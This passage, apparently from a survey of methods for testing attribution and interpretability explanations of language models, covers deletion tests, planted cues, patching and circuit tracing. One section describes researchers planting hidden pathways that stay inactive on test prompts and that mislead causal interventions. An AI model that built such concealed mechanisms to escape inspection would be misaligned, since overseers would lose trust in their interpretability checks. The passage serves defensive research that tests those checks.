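Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are harder to satisfy automatically because they involve removing several words together. Zhou and Shah searched for the ranking that does best on them using beam search, which builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step.

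| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search was also slightly faster than LIME. Zhou and Shah recommend their method and ask why anyone who accepts these scores as the measure of quality would use another. Anyone who hesitates to follow their advice presumably thinks faithfulness involves something the scores don't measure.

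A good sufficiency score can come partly from how a model reacts to text with missing words. Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words and kept the best one, which beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. On one dataset, a better search found words that left the model about 21 points more confident than the full text did, much as "did" alone raised confidence in the question about Tesla. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the best random sets preserved the confidence of ordinary classifiers, but confidence fell by 15 points in classifiers trained on inputs with gaps.

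Deletion curves are still widely used. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method won all 40 comparisons on two datasets, and infers that the method better captures the models' causal reasoning. The wins are good evidence that the method finds tokens whose removal affects the output, but they don't establish the claim about reasoning.

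### Scores that keep more words

To avoid removing whole words in a fixed order, Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test in 2024. Every token gets a score between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability of keeping it. If a token is not kept, zeros replace its embedding. Soft sufficiency is then

max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

where D is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the full prompt and for the partly blank one, and D₀ is the same distance for a completely blank prompt. Soft comprehensiveness uses the scores as probabilities of removal instead, and equals D/D₀. Higher is better for both.

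Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this test. The expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores, so a method can do well just by giving high scores. Suppose method A scores four words 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and method B gives them the squares of those numbers. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but A keeps 3 words on average and B keeps 2.3.

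Their correction raises all of a method's scores to some power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the input on average. In the example, taking square roots turns B's scores into A's, so the methods tie. Huang and Chan repeat this for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve. These are the sufficiency results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews (the original and corrected scores are on different scales):

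| Method | Words kept in the original test | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

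Random scores drop from second place to last. Attention rises from the bottom of the ranking to the top, as does Value Zeroing, which blanks one token's representation at a time.

Across five datasets, no method was clearly best on corrected sufficiency. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's combination of gradients and attention, had the highest average comprehensiveness on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B. But it had an advantage, because Huang and Chan chose how many layers it uses separately for each dataset and model, keeping the setting that did best on the corrected tests. When they froze the attention weights at their values for the full prompt, Grad-ELLM fell to seventh of nine in comprehensiveness on Llama-3.1-8B.

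The correction also leaves some odd results. On short film reviews with Mistral, random scores had the highest corrected comprehensiveness. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) judges tests by their "diagnosticity", which is how often they score a real explanation as more faithful than a random one. This check is useful, but it assumes that the real explanation is more faithful.

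### Retraining after removal

When deleting features lowers a model's output, the cause may be that evidence was lost or that the altered input is unfamiliar to the model. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to separate the two. It removes the features that the explanations score highest from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. The new model was trained on inputs with these gaps, so a large drop in accuracy should mean that the explanations had identified important information.

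However, the information may be important to the new model and not to the original one. Suppose "superb" alone would give the right label for 95% of reviews and "great" for 80%, and the original model uses only "great". If a faithful explanation marks "great", the new model learns to use "superb" and gets 95% right. If a false explanation marks "superb", the new model has only "great" and gets 80%. The false explanation causes the larger drop, so it scores better on the test. Li and colleagues' retrained networks made the same kind of substitution among the numbers in their word embeddings.

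The new model can also learn to predict the label from the position of the gaps, for example if a method marks early words in positive reviews and late words in negative ones. Hase and colleagues point out that the test needs a whole dataset of explanations, so it can't show whether any particular one is right. According to *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), Madsen and colleagues applied a repeated version of the test to LSTMs and found that the methods' performance depended on the task.

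### Planting a known cue

Bastings and colleagues instead made sure they knew the right answer by inserting invented words into copies of real examples and letting those words determine the label. In the simplest case, one word means label 0 and another means label 1. In a harder case, both words appear and their order determines the label. These examples added 20% to the training data.

Bastings and colleagues confirmed that the models had learned the rule by testing them on new examples with planted words. The models were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained only on the original data were 50% accurate, so the rest of the text did not indicate the label. The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top for short film reviews.

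| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The gradient norm was nearly perfect for BERT, though it had done worst of the real methods on comprehensiveness in Zhou and Shah's experiment. The settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradients instead of taking their norm cut the one-word result from 0.99 to 0.41. With a padding token as the baseline, integrated gradients found only 14% of the words in ordered pairs.

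Zhou and Shah explain that this test avoids the circularity because it uses information that the explanation method doesn't have. In their version, the choice between common words such as "a" and "the" gave away the label. SHAP found 65% of these words, beam search found 60%, and removing one word at a time found 40%, compared with 27% for random scores.

The test assumes a method that finds planted cues will also find natural ones, but an invented word that fully determines the label is probably easier to find than most natural cues. The results for BERT and the LSTM also differ so much that neither is a good guide to a large language model.

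For language models, a false statement in the prompt can serve as the known cue. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) used passages such as one that places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" has used the passage, while one that answers "Newport" has used its memory. A faithful explanation should give the passage more weight when the answer is "Ankara".

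They tested five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and measured how much the five highest scores in the passage reduced the uncertainty about which source the model had used. Removing one token at a time typically reduced it by about 20%. Integrated gradients and attention reduced it by only about 9%, even though both do well on removal tests. Integrated gradients often ranked the answer word near the top when a model had copied the answer from the passage, but it ranked the passage's words about as highly when the model had ignored them. A high score for "Ankara" was therefore poor evidence that the model had used the passage.

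With two conflicting passages, the best method was Sun and colleagues' MechLight. It finds the attention head that most favours the model's answer over the rival, measured by logit difference, and shows which tokens that head attends to. It reduced the uncertainty by about 25%, but it needed to be given the rival answer in advance. All the methods had trouble with long passages. Removal and integrated gradients tended to highlight the later passage, and the two attention-based methods tended to highlight the earlier one, regardless of which the model had used.

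### Predicting the model's behaviour

Simulatability can also serve as a test of faithfulness. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) measured simulatability in a controlled study. Participants predicted a model's answers before and after studying explanations. They made these predictions on new inputs, so the explanations couldn't give away the answers. Of five kinds of explanation, only a few clearly helped in any test. LIME helped with tabular data but not clearly with text. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped. In Yin and Neubig's later study, participants saw an explanation of the same prediction they had to guess, which is an easier task.

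Studies with people are slow, so some researchers use a language model as the judge. In *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*, Urban (2026) gave an eight-billion-parameter judge a news article and five summaries, and asked which summary the small model DistilBART had written. The judge also saw a few examples of DistilBART's work, with or without MExGen's highlights of the influential sentences or phrases. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The judge was right 6.4% of the time without highlights and at most 8.6% with them, a difference within the variation between runs. On a second set of articles, highlighted phrases lowered its accuracy from 6.2% to less than 5%.

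This result reflects the judge and the task more than MExGen. The judge chose Llama-3's summary more than 80% of the time, apparently because it was the most fluent. In one article, all the relevant summaries drew on the same opening sentences, so even a perfectly faithful highlight of them would not have shown which model wrote which summary. In Mayne and colleagues' study, by contrast, explanations in words did help other models make predictions. The result of a simulation test depends on whether the explanation contains information that the task requires and whether the judge can use it.

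### Disagreement and stability

Methods often disagree about the same prediction. In one of Bastings and colleagues' examples, BERT rated a film-review sentence that contained the name "eastwood". The gradient norm gave the name the highest score of any token, LIME and gradient × input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer could not tell from these scores whether names influence the classifier. The methods may disagree partly because they define importance differently. The gradient norm has no sign, so a word that counts strongly against a label can get the highest gradient norm and the lowest LIME score. Agreement would not prove that the methods are right, because they could share a fault, such as an unsuitable baseline.

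An explanation can also change when the text changes slightly. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scored words by removing them one at a time, then made small edits to the texts, such as typos, missing words and synonyms. They measured the flip rate, the share of cases in which the highest-scoring word changed, over 64,800 cases from three classification datasets.

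| Models | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| BERT and RoBERTa (110–125 million parameters) | 0.470 |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.149 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.119 |
| Llama 70B | 0.083 |

The pattern was similar when Zhang and colleagues counted only cases where the predicted label stayed the same. They acknowledge that the gap between BERT and the larger models could come from size, design or both, and they warn that a model's explanations can be stable and still misleading.

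In their procedure, the leftmost word counts as the top word when several tie for the highest score. Suppose a model is so confident that removing any single word leaves its probability at 1.00. Every word then scores zero, and the explanation is always the first word. Most typos would leave that explanation unchanged, so the flip rate would be near zero, but the explanation would reveal nothing about the model. Some of the stability of larger models may come from such ties, even when the comparison is restricted to unchanged labels. Counting the tied scores could establish whether it does.

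Some instability is also correct. If an edit deletes the word that mattered most, a faithful explanation has to name another one.

### Matching the test to the use

| Purpose | Suitable test | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which parts of a prompt to cut | Remove those parts together and measure the output | Remove whole sentences or passages if that is what users will do |
| Compare methods on one model | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Remove the same amount for each method and include random scores |
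| Look for spurious cues in a classifier | Plant a cue of the suspected kind | Use the same type of model and the same settings |
| Check whether highlights show which source a model used | Prompts that contradict the model's memory | Include cases where it ignores the prompt |
| Learn which features carry information in a dataset | Retraining after removal | Don't treat the result as a fact about the original model |
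| Help people anticipate a model's answers | Simulation on new inputs | Compare with a group that sees no explanations |
| Keep explanations consistent in an audit | Flip rate under realistic edits | Test faithfulness separately and count ties |

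## What attribution scores can and cannot tell about the computation

People use attribution scores to draw conclusions about a model's behaviour, such as what it would output for a different input, and about its mechanism, the steps by which it computed its output. Both kinds of conclusion can be wrong even if the scores are correct.

### Scores that add up

Shapley values and integrated gradients have a reputation for reliability, partly because they satisfy two mathematical properties. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define them as follows:

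- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline: Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]. Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy is essentially the same property.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to fix a fault in plain gradients. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Integrated gradients instead average the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

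IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the slope in this example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

Two attribution methods can both satisfy completeness and linearity and still give different scores. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give the first number all the credit, because it is the smaller one at every point along the path. Shapley values give each number 1/2, because the output stays at 0 unless both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

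### Two words that cancel out

Consider a model that flags a review as negative if it contains exactly one of the words "not" and "terrible". It flags "not good" and "terrible acting", but it doesn't flag "not terrible".

| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| Both | 0 |
| One only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

When both words are present, each has a Shapley value of 0. Whichever word we add first raises the output by 1, and the other then lowers it by 1, so each word's average effect is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. But removing either word changes the output from 0 to 1. Both words would also have Shapley values of 0 in a model that ignores the text and always outputs 0.

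Integrated gradients also give 0 if we write the output as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, because the slope along the path is 1 − 2α, which averages to zero. In a long text, LIME gives each of the two words a score of about −0.26 at the default kernel width and 0 with a very wide kernel. Removing one word at a time gives each word −1, and a method that scores pairs would give an interaction of 0 − 1 − 1 = −2.

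Here, a word with a score of zero still has an effect, but researchers do read zero as "no effect". Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on a measure of survival. Two criteria that interacted the way "not" and "terrible" do would both look irrelevant.

### No better than a guess

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem is much more general. They ask how the output changes when one feature moves a limited distance from its current value. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval. The applicant earns $50,000, and the baseline income is $20,000. Here are the chances of approval given by three made-up models that use only income.

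| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| $45,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| $50,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $55,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Score for income | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

When a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the output at $50,000 minus the output at $20,000. Models A and B get the same score, but a raise would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B. Models A and C behave identically near $50,000, yet their scores have opposite signs.

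Suppose a user has a rule for turning the score into a verdict of "rising" or "falling". If the rule gives "rising" with probability τ when the score is 0.4, it is right with probability τ about model A and 1 − τ about model B. The two add up to 1, just as they would if the user ignored the score and flipped a coin. The theorem extends this to any complete and linear method, any rule, and any two local behaviours that a user might want to tell apart:

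specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity and sensitivity are the rule's chances of being right about each of the two behaviours, measured on whichever model it handles worst.

The theorem assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values around its present one, that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models do not, and for linear models the scores correctly show how the output responds.

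Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for features with more than a few discrete values, such as a position in a text that could hold any token. The theorem doesn't cover the example with "not" and "terrible", because a word that is either present or absent has only two values, but attribution fails there in a similar way. Contrastive explanations have the same problem, because the logit difference between a target and a foil is another output to which the theorem applies.

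The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it covers the worst case over a large set of models, and the models that training produces might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied averages. They consider models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the baseline, they prove that the sign of the score at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of these models.

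The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete. The gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. But how small the changes must be depends on the model, and deleting a word is usually a large change.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attribution scores are more reliable for trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and explained 20 test examples per network. They checked whether the scores could show which direction of change in a feature raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the true answers, they moved one feature at a time in 20 steps, up to 10% of its range in each direction, and recorded the output.

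SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because the questions were local and the networks simple. On images, every method was close to random guessing. Integrated gradients generally worked less well with a baseline that set all features to zero than with one that set them to their minimum values.

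The image results are less worrying than they look, because each feature was a single pixel, and few people want to know the effect of slightly changing one pixel. None of the datasets contained text, but the results for tables show that ordinary training does not reliably prevent the failures the theorem allows.

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model to find out. To check whether the output is sensitive to a feature, they try n random values near the present one and see whether any of them changes the output by more than a chosen amount ε. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of

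1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the size of the range and L is a limit on how steeply the output can change. If L is 1, the range is 0.05 and a change of 0.01 matters, five runs are enough for a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, and ten features need about 20,000 runs. Also, nobody usually knows L for a language model. Many questions about text are much easier, however. To learn what the model would do without the word "not", a user can delete it and run the model once.

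### Features that carry the same information

Some people want to generalise beyond a single trained model, for example to learn which features matter in a dataset. Correlated features make this difficult. If "great" and "superb" always appeared together in the training data, one training run might produce a classifier that relies on "great" and another run one that relies on "superb", and both would do equally well on that data.

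Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that in such cases no ranking of features can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that it agrees with the importance scores of each model.
- It is stable, meaning that it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It ranks every pair of features. They call this "complete", but it has nothing to do with scores adding up.

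The proof is short. Suppose one model gives "great" a higher score than "superb" and another does the reverse. A ranking that covers every pair has to put one of the two words first, and a stable ranking has to put the same word first for both models. A ranking that does both is therefore unfaithful to one of the models.

The theorem assumes that retraining can reverse the order, so it is more informative to know how often this happens. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and they consider this an underestimate because their survey often lacked the power to detect instability. They recommend averaging scores from 25 or more separately trained models, which reduces reversals to below 1% and gives interchangeable features roughly equal scores.

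The averaged scores describe what the training procedure tends to produce. They may be wrong about the one model that a bank actually uses, which might rely entirely on income while others rely on the ratio of debt to income. The result also concerns a feature's overall importance across a dataset, so it doesn't show that the explanation of any single prediction is wrong. It is a reason not to treat one model's scores as facts about the data. (Caraker and colleagues describe the earlier theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.)

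### One function, two mechanisms

Even perfect knowledge of a model's behaviour may not reveal its mechanism. A method that only runs the model on chosen inputs computes its scores from the outputs alone, so it must give the same scores to two networks that give the same output for every input. If those networks use different steps, the scores can't show which steps either of them used.

Two small networks illustrate this. Both implement the exactly-one-word model, where x₁ and x₂ are each 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it is absent.

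- **Counting network:** h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂
- **Comparing network:** h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), output = h₁ + h₂

| Words present | Counting network's hidden units | Comparing network's hidden units | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second only | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

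The counting network counts the words and makes a correction if it finds both. The comparing network checks whether either word appears without the other. Removing words, fitting a LIME surrogate and calculating Shapley values all give the same results for the two networks.

Gradient methods use the model's weights only to calculate how steeply the output changes. Two networks with the same output at every point, including points between real inputs, also have the same slopes, so gradients can't distinguish them either. The toy networks don't meet this condition, since at (0.5, 0.5) the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0.

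Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give identical scores to any two networks that compute the same function, a property they call implementation invariance, and they designed integrated gradients to satisfy it. They wanted to understand how a network's output depends on its input, without the scores varying with details such as the random numbers at the start of training. Integrated gradients therefore cannot reveal the mechanism a network uses to compute its output.

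According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP also has this property, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not. Lacking the property doesn't mean that a method shows how a network computes its answer, because the scores may differ between two networks due to architectural details that are irrelevant to either computation.

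Even a full list of a language model's outputs would leave its steps undetermined. The argument for this doesn't depend on finding two separately trained models that agree on every input, which they will almost never do. For example, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, adds numbers such as 36 and 59. They found some internal units that estimate the rough size of the sum and others that look up the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. A person would more likely add the columns and carry a 1. Haiku correctly answered all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so changing the digits changes its answer exactly as it would change the answer of someone who adds by carrying.

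### What dependence rules out

Behaviour is still evidence about mechanism, because knowing what an output depends on rules out many possible mechanisms. If a classifier changes its answer from "wolf" to "husky" when the snow is covered, its answer does not depend on the animal alone. The four outputs of the exactly-one-word model rule out any network that gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. Often, knowing what an output depends on is enough. A developer who learns that a classifier relies on newsgroup headers can remove them from the training data without knowing how the network processes them.

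How many mechanisms we can rule out depends on the result. If altering a feature changes the output, the feature can affect the output by some route. No change is weaker evidence, because the model may still have used the feature. The keyword program in the first section returned Positive because it found "great", but it would have returned Positive without it. Even a change may be misleading if the altered input is so unusual that the model handles it by steps it didn't use on the original. We can also rule out only the mechanisms we have thought of, and these are hard to think of for a network that nobody designed by hand.

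### Replacing hidden states

We can tell the counting network from the comparing network by changing their hidden units. Activation patching does this by running the model on an input x, replacing one of its hidden states h with the value from a run on another input x′, and measuring the change:

effect of h = LD(x) − LD(x with h from x′)

LD is usually the logit difference between two answers. Here the prediction difference is for a hidden state instead of a word, and the other run provides the baseline.

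Suppose both words are present, and we replace the second hidden unit with its value from a run with only the first word. In the comparing network, the unit stays at 0 and the output doesn't change. In the counting network, the unit falls from 1 to 0 and the output rises from 0 to 2. Patching therefore distinguishes the networks. But the counting network never outputs 2 on a real input. The patch has put it in the state (2, 0), where the first unit registers two words but the second doesn't apply the correction.

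Patching can also measure how much of a feature's effect passes through a particular place. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, removed a visual cue from a photograph, such as the water behind a bird, and measured the fall in the logit of the predicted class. They then ran the original photograph again, but at one layer replaced the states at the cue's location with those from the photograph without it. Their score is

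W = (fall in the logit after patching) / (fall in the logit after removing the cue)

If removing the water lowers the logit by 4 and patching lowers it by 3, W is 0.75. The score was high in early layers, but in late layers patching the original location no longer undid the cue's effect, because information about the cue had spread to other places. A score near zero at a late layer therefore doesn't mean the cue had stopped mattering.

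The results of a patching experiment depend on the experimenter's choices, much as the results of removing words do. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) lists these choices as the pair of prompts, the method of altering them, the size of the replaced part and the measure of the output.

### Backup components

Redundancy causes the same problem inside a model as among input words. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Earlier research identified three attention heads that help write the name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three changes the logit difference between the names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

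Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can't always distinguish a backup head from an irrelevant one, since both may have no effect while the main heads are present. So they measure each head's effect with the three main heads present and again with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads, which did similar damage, it ranked the backup higher about 40% of the time, so the result depended on which heads they removed.

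This approach requires knowing the main heads beforehand. Without a hypothesis about which heads matter, there are too many combinations to test, as there are when removing words from a long review.

### What counts as a missing signal

A removed hidden state also needs a baseline. Researchers commonly set it to zero, use its average over a dataset, or take a value from another prompt. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that these choices remove different amounts of the same signal. They compared pairs of prompts with opposite answers, one true statement and one false, and measured each replacement on a scale λ. On this scale, 1 is the unit's original value, −1 is its value for the opposite prompt, and 0 is halfway between. Suppose a unit has a value of 8 for the true statement and 2 for the false one:

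| Replacement | Value | λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 |
| Average over a dataset | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Midpoint of the pair | 5 | 0 |
| Value from the opposite prompt | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.67 |

In this invented case, replacing the unit's value with its dataset average would leave half of the signal in place, while replacing it with zero would push the unit further towards "false" than the false statement does. Two researchers who chose different replacement values could correctly report very different effects for the same unit.

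The scale also led Ahmad and colleagues to a different account of compensation. In four models, the contributions of 68 of the 81 internal directions they tested changed roughly in a straight line with λ, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on only after the main unit failed should stay flat and then jump. Of these directions, 52 work against the main signal even in a normal run. When the signal weakens, their opposition weakens too, which looks like repair. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's circuit for names.

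Most of this evidence comes from one task, and the linear relationship holds only for values between those of the two prompts. Removing a single component can understate how much it normally contributes, because other heads may compensate by becoming active or by no longer having an opposing effect.

### States that never occur naturally

The counting network's state of (2, 0) is an internal state that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined three common kinds of intervention and found that all of them moved hidden states away from the model's natural range. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, but harmful if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, because the output may then change as the researcher predicted, but for the wrong reason.

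*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether this would be noticed by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not affect the models' ordinary answers. An intervention counted as a success if it changed the sign of the logit difference to match that of another prompt, for example by making the model favor "she" over "he".

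Distributed alignment search learns a direction in the hidden states that controls the answer. When it was trained with the more visible kinds of planted pathway present, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. A researcher would have seen the expected answer and concluded that the method had found the model's own mechanism. Checking how far the altered state was from natural ones did not help, because on this task the altered states that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than those in the other successes.

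The problem seems to be less common in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% in one setting, where Liu and Chen kept the search from using the directions that carry most of the relevant information. That restriction makes wrong answers more likely, so 30% is not a typical error rate. But their test can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, so the low figures don't rule out the problem.

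### Circuit tracing

Patching tests one hypothesis at a time. Circuit tracing, introduced by Ameisen and colleagues, is meant to map all the steps behind one output. Like LIME, it uses a surrogate, but this one imitates the model's internal computation as well as its output.

A transformer has attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs using millions of units. At most a few hundred units are active at each token, and researchers label them much as they label the units of a sparse autoencoder. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model.

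For each prompt, they then build a local replacement model. It keeps the attention patterns from the original run and adds a correction wherever the transcoder's output is wrong. With these in place, the influence of one unit on another is simply

influence = activation of the first unit × weight of the connection

and the influences on a unit add up to its total input. The result is a graph from the prompt to the output. For "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths. They begin at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through units for the first letter of each word, and end at "DAG".

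The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is true by construction, so it is no evidence that the steps are the same. Other measurements are more informative. Most of these are for a research model with 18 layers:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacement model without corrections has the same most probable next token | 50% of prompts |
| Share of influence on the output that the graph traces to the prompt rather than to corrections | 61% |
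| Rank correlation between one unit's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing it | 0.72 |
| Similarity between the effects of a change in the two models, one layer later (1 means the same direction) | about 0.8 |

The correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs contain information about the original model. But the agreement gets much worse over several layers, so long chains of steps are less trustworthy than short ones. Tan and colleagues' graphs of relevance between layers need the same kind of test.

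The 50% figure comes from fairly hard prompts, since Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the model predicted with over 80% confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still gives it as the standard result. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on prompts from its own tasks. The two figures don't show that replacement models have improved by that much, because both the models and the prompts are different. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how well a transcoder reproduces each MLP's output from how well the whole replacement model matches the original. Both matter if the replacement is supposed to explain the behaviour by itself.

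*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that matching outputs tests only behaviour, so it can't distinguish two mechanisms that behave alike. This is the earlier argument about the counting and comparing networks, applied to the surrogate. Circuit tracing partly answers it, because the transcoder has to match the output of every layer, and researchers can check the graph by changing units in the original model. These tests exclude many wrong mechanisms, but some remain. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer shows a chain of seven "Copenhagen" units, each activating the next. The cross-layer version shows them as units in the first layer. If the original model works through the chain, the simpler cross-layer graph is wrong about its steps.

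These checks have the familiar problems of removal. Setting units to zero often changed the output too little, so Ameisen and colleagues had to set them to negative multiples of their original values. They suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms only partly. Such large changes may also push the model into states it never reaches naturally.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out how the model computes where to attend. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to units that respond to the text after "(B)". The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information affected the answer by changing where the model attended.

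The graphs also leave out inactive units, although a unit's inactivity may be what matters. Haiku has units that lead it to say it can't answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To find these units, Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented Michael Batkin. They focused on units that were active in at least one prompt of each pair, including those active for Batkin but inactive for Jordan.
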